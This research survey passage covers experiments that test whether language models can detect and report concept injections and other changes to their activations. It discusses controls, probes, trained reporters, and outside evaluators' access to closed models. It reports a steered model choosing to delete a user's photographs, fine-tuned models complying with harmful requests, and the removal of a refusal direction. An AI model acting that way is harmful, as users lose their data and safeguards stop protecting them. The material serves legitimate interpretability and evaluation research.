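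Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. Localisation fell to chance beyond layer 8, and accuracy in comparing strengths averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30. The researchers explain this with the model's *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In a version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 and found that all 32 heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. The model needed many more layers to turn that signal into an answer. Its provisional answer, read off at each layer, was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection left too few layers to produce an answer, and the disturbance also faded as it passed through them.

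The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, and in the localisation task they wrote that the model detected an injected thought. The model could not answer that nothing had changed. It could find a change it had been told about, but the tasks didn't test whether it would have noticed the change on its own.

### Anything unusual

Even a model with no bias towards "yes" might be detecting only that a trial is strange. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true on the same trials, so accuracy can't show which one the model is reporting. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations alone but put twenty sentences before the usual prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that the concept was the key to happiness, and so on.

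When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B made few false alarms on ordinary trials and detected a fair share of the injections, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections on many of the trials with added text. The clearest case was Gemma-3-27B, which reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 10.9% of the injection trials and 48.5% of the trials with added text.

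This version is slightly unfair. When the model has just been told in the prompt that everything is about sushi, neither available answer is a good description, and "injected thought" is arguably the better of the two. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version in which they explained all three kinds of trial and offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. They used the layer and strength at which each model did best. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

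| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added text to the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a concept, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. With the other wording, it answered "injection" disproportionately often and performed near chance. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier success is consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity and is not evidence that their reports track changes to their activations in particular.

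The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after added text, so with this wording its answers did carry some information about the source. Llama also answered "nothing" on 55% of the added-text trials, although the twenty sentences were visible and a careful reader could have identified every one of these trials without introspection. Its failure may therefore reflect a poor understanding of the task as much as a lack of access to its own states.

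Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them, just as a person can feel suddenly uneasy without knowing whether something they read caused it. So a model that fails this test may still be able to introspect, but the failure shows that evaluators can't infer from injection and sham trials alone that a model detected an intervention on its activations.

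### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that when a model detects an injected thought about bread, it usually detects only that something is wrong, not that the thought is about bread. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, up to 53.9% of Qwen's usable replies reported a detection, but at most 13.9% named the right concept.

When the models named the wrong concept, their guesses looked like the default words a model gives when it has to name something. Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". When asked only to "name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.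 A model with partial access to the content should produce near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans", but the guesses had no such relation to the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct names to steering, which continues while the model writes until it eventually says the word. Three further experiments support this account:

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often after injections at layer 50 or later.
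- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.
- When they wrote the concept into the conversation beforehand, in place of the model's "Ok", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. There were still no false alarms on sham trials.

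The evidence that detection and naming are separate processes is strong, but the claim that models have no access to the content is less secure. Wrong guesses come, by definition, from trials in which the model failed to identify the concept, so they can't show what happened when it succeeded. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early didn't significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so continued steering at those layers can't be the main source of the correct names. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with the stored context is also evidence against the claim that models have no access, although, as Lederman and Mahowald reply, it doesn't show that the model recognised the concept.

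Correctly naming the injected concept should add little to an evaluator's confidence that a model has detected something. The list of concepts should also leave out the model's most common guesses. If "apple" were on the list, Qwen would often name that concept correctly without any information about what the researchers had injected.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt that explains an experiment may include example answers, and a model can imitate these instead of consulting anything internal. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Konrad tested how far misleading examples can shift a model's report. The experiment used vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

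Konrad first steered a model towards one emotion, such as joy, and recorded its answers to introspective questions. The same model, without steering, then had to say what it would answer if someone steered it towards joy. In some trials, the prompt contained four example answers that really came from steering towards another emotion, such as anger. Konrad scored each report by how many content words it shared with the real anger answer, minus how many it shared with the real joy answer:

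pull = overlap(report, anger answer) − overlap(report, joy answer)

Each overlap runs from 0 to 1, so a positive pull means that the report was closer to the wrong emotion.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong examples, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
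| Wrong examples, falsely labelled | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The misleading examples pulled all three models towards the wrong emotion. In the last two rows, which used a different answer format, the model first had to state which emotion the examples belonged to. The same examples had almost no effect when that statement was correct, but when it was false they again pulled Gemma and Llama, though not Qwen, towards the wrong emotion. The effect of the examples therefore depended on how they were described in the prompt.

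This result has only limited relevance to injection experiments. The reporting model was not steered, so it had no altered state to detect and could only predict the effect of a hypothetical change. It also predicted badly without examples. A perfect report would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model, but the actual reports got only about 1–3% of the way there. The examples therefore had hardly any accurate self-knowledge to override.

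The method is still a useful control for injection experiments. If the prompt contains examples, an evaluator can change them while keeping the injection the same. If the answer in every example is position 3 and the injection is at position 6, the model should still report 6 if its report is grounded in its state.

### Ten positions or "none"

The strongest reply to these objections comes from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Its experiment, described earlier, alters one position without changing the text, and the model must locate the change among ten labelled tokens or answer "none". The score depends only on which permitted answer has the highest logit for the first token of the reply, so the model can't infer the answer from words it has already written, and no second model has to judge the answer.

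Steering that pushes the model towards "yes" can't produce a high score, because "yes" isn't one of the possible answers. Steering that pushes it away from "none" could make it name a position, but wouldn't help it pick the right one. A vector for bread also doesn't make "6" more likely than "7", so steering can't supply the answer directly, as it can when the model has to name the concept. The researchers also used letters and number words as labels, and shuffled the order of the labels in half of the settings.

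| | Correct position, mean | Lowest to highest | Correct "none", mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 44–65% | 89% | 73–97% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 27–72% | 63% | 13–97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 39–84% | 88% | 50–100% |

The ranges cover six label settings. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%, and every model beat that in every setting.

Two further controls test simpler explanations. Random vectors of the same size gave accuracy below 10%, so the model can't locate a disturbance from its size alone. Replacing a labelled token with the concept word itself, without an injection, also gave low accuracy. This is partial evidence against the objection by Singh and colleagues, because a model that reported any irregularity might be expected to report an odd word too. The evidence is only partial because a single word in a list is much less conspicuous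 than twenty sentences about an obsession.

The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best localisation, then kept the 300 concepts that models located most accurately in preliminary tests, so the averages are higher than a typical concept would score. They tested the models on 100 of these concepts with new sets of tokens, so the results should hold for concepts of this kind. The selection also weakens the comparison with random vectors, because the concepts were chosen for being easy to locate. LLaMA was also unreliable when nothing had changed. With shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time, so its report of a change in that setting would be very weak evidence that one had occurred.

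The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, by copying the outputs of selected heads from one run into another. In each model they found two groups:

- *Gate heads*, 32 heads in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports any change. Giving them their outputs from an unaltered run made the model answer "none" more often despite an injection. Giving them their outputs from an altered run made it report a position when there was no injection.
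- *Router heads*, one or two heads in a later layer, help select the position. When the researchers redirected their attention to another labelled token, the answer tended to follow.

In one experiment, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. Reporting a change and locating it are therefore partly separate processes inside the model, as detecting and naming a concept also seem to be.

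### Does detecting an anomaly count as introspection?

Suppose a model passes all these controls, and the best explanation is that its heads respond to activations that don't fit their surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether that would be introspection.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* treats a model's detection of an internal change as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. The researchers see the gate heads as evidence for the last condition, since information about the position can reach the router heads without producing a report. Lederman and Mahowald also count detection without content as introspection, and consider this compatible with leading theories in philosophy and psychology. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's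 account, in which people get a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was.

Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its own representations, so a reliable signal isn't enough. They compare this to programs that can obtain descriptions of their own values and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values. They also borrow the philosopher William Ramsey's example of a thermostat, whose metal strip bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds nothing to the explanation unless something else uses it as one. A feature that responds to odd activations may likewise be only a step in a causal process. *Detecting the Disturbance* gives a similar account of the mechanism, attributing its results to the general-purpose machinery that handles ordinary text, but still calls them partial introspection.

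Much of this disagreement is about the word. Both sides can accept that a model accurately reported a change at position 6 and that the report depended on the change, and an evaluator can record both facts. The disagreement matters in practice when someone wants to treat the ability as general self-monitoring.

Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make real monitoring more plausible. The signal should respond to various kinds of abnormal processing, it should be distinguishable from cues that merely accompany an intervention, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing more doubt about an answer. The localisation study provides some evidence of the second kind, since random vectors of equal size didn't produce accurate reports. The concepts that models located well also changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more than other concepts,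 but the heads responded more strongly to those changes. None of these experiments tested whether a model uses the signal for anything except answering the researchers' question.

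## Interpreting a model's failure to report a change

When researchers alter a model's activations and the model answers that nothing has changed, it may have had no information about the change. It may also have had the information without using it in its answer, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a correct report. An evaluator can read the information with a probe, and may be able to prompt or train the model to report it, only if the information is still in the activations. If the test was not sensitive enough, the failure is very weak evidence about the model.

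### Telling the explanations apart

If a probe can distinguish altered activations from unaltered ones, the information is present in the activations. A *known positive*, a model trained to make the report in question, shows that the test can register a success. An *equivalence bound* is the largest effect consistent with the data. The table shows how to interpret these three results together.

| Probe | Known positive | Effect the data still allow | Most likely reading |
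|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | Passes | Tiny | The information was absent, or in a form the probe couldn't read |
| Above chance | Passes | Tiny | The information was present but didn't reach this answer |
| Above chance | Fails | Any | The test may be unable to register a correct report |
| Above chance | Passes | Large | There were too few trials to decide |

An equivalence bound is necessary because a result can be "not significantly different from chance" either because the model's reports are uninformative or because the experiment was too small to show that they are informative. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin δ. For an AUROC, the evaluator tests two claims, that the true value is at least 0.5 + δ and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. If the data reject both, the evaluator can conclude that the true value lies between those bounds.

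Ferrara didn't choose a margin in advance, but calculated the smallest one the data support. For a score slightly above chance, this is

δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z(0.95) × SE

where SE is the standard error and z(0.95) is 1.645. The AUROC in the largest set of trials was about 0.5007, and the published margins imply a standard error of about 0.00024. This gives 0.0007 + 1.645 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11 percentage points. At a far stricter significance level (p < 0.0001), the margin was 0.15 points. An AUROC of 0.5007 from yes-or-no answers means that 10,000 intervention trials produce about 14 more "yes" answers than 10,000 sham trials. No monitoring system could use a difference that small.

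### Eight models that didn't report interventions

That result comes from Open-Weight Masked Introspection, the framework Ferrara used to make over 78,000 measurements on eight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara took questions from twelve standard benchmarks, altered each model's activations at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. No model's answers distinguished these interventions from sham trials. The answers were no better in a further 19,520 measurements on three of the models, which covered other parts of the network, including individual attention heads, at six depths from layer 8 to layer 31.

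Ferrara looked for the missing information in two models, and probes found it in both. At layer 16, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for Mistral-7B. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors on 48 held-out examples from either model, although the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Each probe read an average over all positions in the prompt, but a model computes its answer at the last position, so these results don't show that the information was available there.

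For the known positive, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report when random directions had replaced some of its activations. The copy was trained on 400 directions and tested on 100 new ones. It was right on all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials, for a d' of 5.15, the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind under the loglinear correction. The questions, answer format and scoring can therefore register a correct report, at least of this kind of change.

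The best reading is that Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B contained information about the change, but their yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it. The other six models weren't probed, so we can't tell whether they also contained it.

### How far the numbers and controls go

The equivalence bound also rests on those two models, with Qwen2.5-7B supplying 7,570 of the 11,216 pairs of trials and Mistral-7B the rest. The test on all eight models produced only 508 usable pairs. Qwen2.5-0.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B contributed just 10 and 12 of these because most of their replies were unreadable, so the test was not sensitive enough for those two models.

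A narrow bound can mislead when a model always gives the same answer. The model's AUROC is then exactly 0.5 in every sample, so extra trials narrow the bound without showing what the model can detect. Qwen2.5-7B was close to this case because it almost never reported a change. The bound also accounts only for sampling error, not for scoring choices. As described earlier, the sign of d' depended on how Ferrara treated unreadable replies, which were more common after interventions than on sham trials.

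Another control, the *impact-matched perturbation*, tests whether a model detects a particular intervention or just general disruption. It is a random change to the activations, scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the real intervention does. Matching only the lengths of the two vectors isn't enough, because a random direction usually has little in common with the directions a model uses and so tends to disrupt the output less than a meaningful vector of the same length. The random vectors in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* matched the concept vectors only in length, so weaker disruption may partly explain why models couldn't locate them.

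Ferrara measured disruption with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the model's next-token probabilities before the change (P) and after it (Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random perturbation closely matched the intervention (0.231 versus 0.234). For Mistral-7B, it was about 40% more disruptive than the intervention (0.080 versus 0.057). For the other six models, Ferrara fixed only the length of the random perturbation.

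This control complicates the main finding. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of trials with a random perturbation, but on only 6.7% of trials with the targeted intervention and 4.5% of sham trials. Phi-4 reported a change on 58% of trials with a random perturbation and 29.5% with the intervention. A random perturbation also changes the activations, so some changes did affect these models' answers. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance. The perturbation could also have made the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The controls can't rule this out because they didn't include unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

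The last control was a *text-only observer*, an unaltered copy of the model that is given only the visible text and answers the same question about the altered model. Ferrara's design calls for the best of three observers, including a stronger model and a trained classifier, but the study used only the weakest. In the main test, the question came before the model had answered the benchmark item, so the observer had only the prompt. This weakness matters little for a null result, because the observer is there to check whether the visible text alone could explain a correct report. Ferrara accepts that a positive result would have required all three observers.

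### A signal in one model's confidence

Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer in the eight-model test, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower after interventions, with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Counting unreadable replies as zero evidence hardly changes the AUROC. Ferrara selected this estimate as the largest of eight and did not correct for that selection, so it may be somewhat too high.

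The information therefore affected something the model wrote, even though its yes-or-no answer was useless. This doesn't show that the model noticed the intervention, because the intervention might have made it less confident about everything. An evaluator could test this by asking for its confidence on unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, under the same intervention.

### An injected "pain" direction

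Most of Ferrara's interventions had no name that a model could report. The follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in the activations of open-weight models. They called it a pain direction because it separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The name isn't evidence that a model feels pain when the direction is active.

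Ferrara added the direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they processed a neutral task and generated an answer, then asked in a new message whether anything had changed. The message offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. The direction can alter the answer to the task, so a model might infer the injection from its own words. Ferrara therefore asked about each transcript twice, once with the direction added to the earlier tokens and once without adding it anywhere. Only a difference between the two reports could be attributed to the internal state.

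There was almost no difference. Llama named the injected pain at only one combination of wording and strength, in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 without it. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. For the two smaller models, Ferrara tested 108 combinations of setup, emotion, wording and strength. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the report was correct only with the vector. When something never happens in 120 trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

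1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

so a rare ability to report the state remains possible.

In those trials, the vector was off while the model wrote its report. Keeping it on at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used made little difference, and the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else. The vector was affecting any judgment about emotion, not just reports about the model's own state.

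The label "pain" may also describe the state poorly. In a check on Llama, none of 160 completions of "I feel:" contained a word for physical pain, while the pain direction often produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless". A model that described this state accurately might not choose "pain". But a poor label can't explain most of the failures, because Qwen2.5-32B in its ordinary form said nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, and the smaller models didn't identify the state in free descriptions.

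The information was also still present at the last position before the report, where a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text was available. This closes the gap left by the earlier probes. Ferrara also trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on 80 tasks. The text of its training transcripts was the same in every condition, so the answer could be learned only from the activations. With the adapter, the models named the right state on all 40 new tasks.

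The direction also changed what the models chose. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a button described as deleting the user's photographs and another described as turning on a desk lamp. The model never chose deletion on sham trials, but did so in 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with a sadness direction and 23% with a random one. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, it chose deletion in 56% of trials with either the pain or the sadness direction. Button order also affected a related choice, in which the harmful button promised relief and deleted the user's files. The model pressed that button in 67% of trials when its description came first and 9% when it came second. These results show that the direction influenced behaviour, but not that the model was trying to escape anything.

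### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests why a model might deny a change that its activations reflect. Macar and colleagues studied injected concepts in Gemma3-27B and found two groups of internal features. *Gate features* promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. *Evidence carriers*, which are mostly in earlier layers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. The model reports a detection only if the gates become weak enough.

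To test this account, the researchers reset the 200 strongest gate features to their values from runs without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they wrote the start of the reply so that the model had to name a concept, it named the right one in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. Information about the concept had survived even though the model mostly denied detecting anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar effect in the localisation task. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the models' reports, and supplying the router heads with location information did not fully bring them back.

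Models learn to answer "no" reliably during the training that follows learning to predict text. Before that training, Gemma3-27B reported detecting an injection on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of sham trials. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published copies from several stages, first distinguished injection trials from sham trials after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training it only to imitate good replies did not produce this ability.

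Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed a direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusal, detection at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model may have needed less evidence to say "yes" after the change, without getting better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one. The new rates give a d', which measures that ability, of about 1.8. The old detection rate would give the same d' if the true false-alarm rate had been about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

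Another experiment used a single trained vector that is always added to the output of one part of a layer. The vector was trained on 400 concepts. On 100 new ones, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and detection with the correct name by 55, without any false alarms. Ordinary prompting had clearly brought out only part of what the model could be made to report.

These findings are compatible with Ferrara's because the tests differ. Gemma3-27B is larger than any model in Ferrara's first study. The researchers also injected concepts into it, while many of Ferrara's interventions blanked out or weakened part of the computation. Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance in Ferrara's test but much better than chance in the localisation study, which used the layer, strength and concepts that worked best.

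Ferrara's answer format may also have hidden some ability, because it required replies in JSON, a structured data format. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" line, Gemma3-27B detected fewer injections, although the much larger Qwen3-235B did not. Ferrara's result is good evidence that these models don't report these interventions when asked in this way. It's much weaker evidence that they can't report changes in general, and Ferrara doesn't claim that they can't.

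### Training models to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models on 500 concepts to detect and name injected concepts, then tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest detection rate after training, at 95.5%, up from 7.9%, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the models reported an injection when there was none. Llama 3 8B's detection rate reached only 43.3%, so training doesn't guarantee a good known positive.

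The trained models had not learned to detect every change to their activations. In tests on Gemma 2 9B using vectors of equal length derived in different ways, detection depended on how closely each vector's direction matched that of the kind used in training.

| How the researchers derived the vector | Cosine similarity to the training kind | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
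| Support vector machine (a type of classifier) | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The zero detection rate for random directions should be interpreted carefully, because an eighth of the training examples paired a random vector with a denial, which taught the model to deny some real changes. When the model answers "no", it means only that it detected no concept vector of a familiar kind, and its activations may still have been altered.

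Training also changed the models in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Detecting an injection didn't help the trained models resist it, and they were more likely than the originals to give the wrong answer a vector promoted. A trained copy is useful for checking a test, but an evaluator can't assume it still behaves like the original.

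The same experiments suggest that weaker reporters would make better known positives, because a near-perfect reporter shows only that a test can detect near-perfect reporting. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that halving the strength of Gemma's adapter cut detection from 95% to 43% and restored most of the model's mathematical ability. An evaluator could test several copies weakened by different amounts to find the poorest reporter that the test can still distinguish from chance.

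### Existing ability or new one?

A trained reporter's success doesn't show that the original model had a hidden ability to report. If a probe can read a signal from the activations, fine-tuning might build something like that probe inside the model and connect it to words. Ferrara acknowledges in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* that the adapter may have created a reporting computation rather than revealed an existing one.

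The results on new states support this explanation. Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five others. Under the wording used in training, Qwen2.5-7B named the new directions in 0–6% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B never did. Qwen always called sadness "pain", the most similar direction in its training. This looks more like a learned list of vectors than a general ability to describe internal states. But training never rewarded the new labels, so it may have taught the model not to use them. With a different wording, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials.

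The models trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa did name new concepts, but that result is also ambiguous. The new vectors came from the same method as the training vectors, and injecting a concept's vector can directly make the model more likely to output the concept's name. The researchers argue that fine-tuning redirected a computation the original model already had. Their evidence is that a simple linear formula predicts how an injected vector will affect a late layer, both before and after training. Like the probe results, this shows that the original model carried the information forward, but not that it could use the information in a report.

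A change that improves a model's reports without teaching it what to report is better evidence that the ability already existed. Removing the refusal direction gave the model no examples of injections or correct answers, and neither did the background document in the stored-context experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Both changes increased claims of detection far more on injection trials than on sham trials. Macar and colleagues' single vector is an intermediate case. They trained it on correct reports, but one fixed vector can store little about 400 separate concepts, and it helped even with injections at later layers than its own.

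A model that learns to report a change may also be combining an existing ability with a new one. Lindsey argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that any mechanism for detecting injections must have developed for some other purpose, since injections don't occur in training. A model might already use a signal for unusual activations in ordinary tasks, and later training might connect that signal to a new kind of report.

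Researchers could investigate this by checking whether a trained copy relies on the same features as the original. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports mixed results for the trained vector. Injections worked best at much the same layers as before, which is why Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly amplified existing components. But the gate features contributed less than before and features in later layers contributed more, so the trained reports seem to have used a partly different mechanism.

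## Choosing between record checks and activation interventions

Access to the model often determines which checks are possible before cost becomes a factor. For example, a chat window doesn't provide the access to activations needed to inject a concept. The table lists five levels of access, and each level usually includes the checks in the rows above it.

| Access | Checks it adds | Work | What the checks can establish |
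|---|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Record checks, foil questions, prompt edits, self-predictions compared with behaviour, a second model as observer | Minutes for a single fact, hundreds or thousands of requests for a rate | Whether a report about input, actions, influences or behaviour is true |
| Token probabilities | Graded answers | Fewer requests than sampling | Small shifts that yes-or-no answers hide |
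| Fine-tuning interface | Implanted preferences, known positives | Hundreds to tens of thousands of training examples, then new measurements of behaviour | Whether reports follow a property the evaluator implanted, and whether a test can register a success |
| Open weights | Probes, concept injection and other activation interventions | Programming, GPU time and many control trials | Whether a report depends on a chosen internal state in that model |
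| Developer's internal access | All of these on a closed model, along with training data and earlier checkpoints | Staff time and, for outsiders, negotiation | The same for the closed model, and when in training a report appeared |

An evaluator can get a more complete record of the model's input through a programming interface than through a chat window. With a programming interface, the evaluator writes the prompt, apart from anything the provider adds, and can save it and send it repeatedly. In a chat window, the evaluator may not see the system prompt, stored memories or cuts to a long conversation.

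Using token probabilities reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs. In the example of the colleague's note, 30 samples per prompt left a margin of error of 23 percentage points. If the model answers with a single letter, one request per prompt gives the probability of B with no sampling error. Most of this advantage disappears if the model reasons first, because the probability of B then depends on the reasoning it happened to write, and the evaluator has to sample that reasoning many times.

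Prompt edits are cheap, and their cost is falling. Each CHIVE investigation cost one to two dollars with Claude Opus, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigator model could run successful ones for less than a tenth of that. Interventions on open models require skill more than money. Martorell and Bianchi used 225 GPU hours to cover eight models, but they also had to validate 32 probes. Ferrara has released the intervention framework as a library that attaches to existing benchmarks, which removes some of the programming.

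Evaluators without their own GPUs can use hosted services. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted interface for changing a model's internal features. A controlled test needs sham trials, random vectors and a choice of layer and strength, so a service that offers only ready-made features isn't enough. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning open models, so evaluators can use it to create known positives but not to perform injections.

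### What outsiders can obtain from closed models

Outside evaluators of closed models have mostly worked with text. OpenAI has let outside laboratories test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testing a model early doesn't give access to its activations. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

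Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute the redactions publicly.

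Excluding architecture could hinder activation interventions, because the experimenter has to choose a layer and know what to change there. METR might need Anthropic's staff or tools to run one.

The public may not see the internal evidence that evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. If an embedded evaluator reported that a model's self-reports were grounded, but the company redacted the experiment, readers would have to trust the evaluator.

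OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each:

- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings.
- METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read transcripts and monitoring records from it.
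- Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment.

Among these remits, only Goodfire's explicitly covers model internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought. Those chains of thought are valuable for checking self-reports, because Young found that models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

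Critics argue that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's own description confirms that the critics are right about the terms so far. At the end of 2026, a few selected organisations can study closed models from inside the company, while everyone else has to rely on text and whatever else the provider's interface offers.

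### How far results from open models carry over

Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's injection experiment on the original model, which isn't accessible outside Anthropic, so they used four open-weight models. They object that the experiment can't distinguish a report of altered activations from a report of anything unusual. This objection concerns the experiment's design, so it applies to any model.

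Measurements from open models are harder to apply to closed ones. The open models often mistook added text for an injection, but Claude might not. Open models also differ greatly from one another. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the same background document greatly improved one model's detection and ruined another's, so there is little reason to expect a closed model to match an open model's success rate. Failures in small models are especially weak evidence, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger and closed systems.

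Mechanisms may generalise across models better than rates do. In models from three developers, researchers found components that suppress or permit reports of a change, which makes a similar arrangement in Claude more plausible. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because those models share the same basic design and the studies were looking for components of this kind.

Anyone with text access to a closed model can run part of Singh and colleagues' test. They can give the model the ordinary prompt and the version with twenty added sentences, then count how often it claims an injection. A high rate on the added-text trials would show that the model often claims an injection when there was none. Only the injection trials need internal access, and an embedded evaluator or the developer could run those.

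### Does internal evidence tell an evaluator more?

Evidence from inside a model is clearly more informative than evidence from its text for testing whether a self-report depends on a particular internal state. Reading transcripts cannot show this dependence. A prompt edit changes the text along with the model's internal state, whereas an activation intervention can change the state alone. If the report also changes, and controls rule out a general push towards one answer, the report depends on that state.

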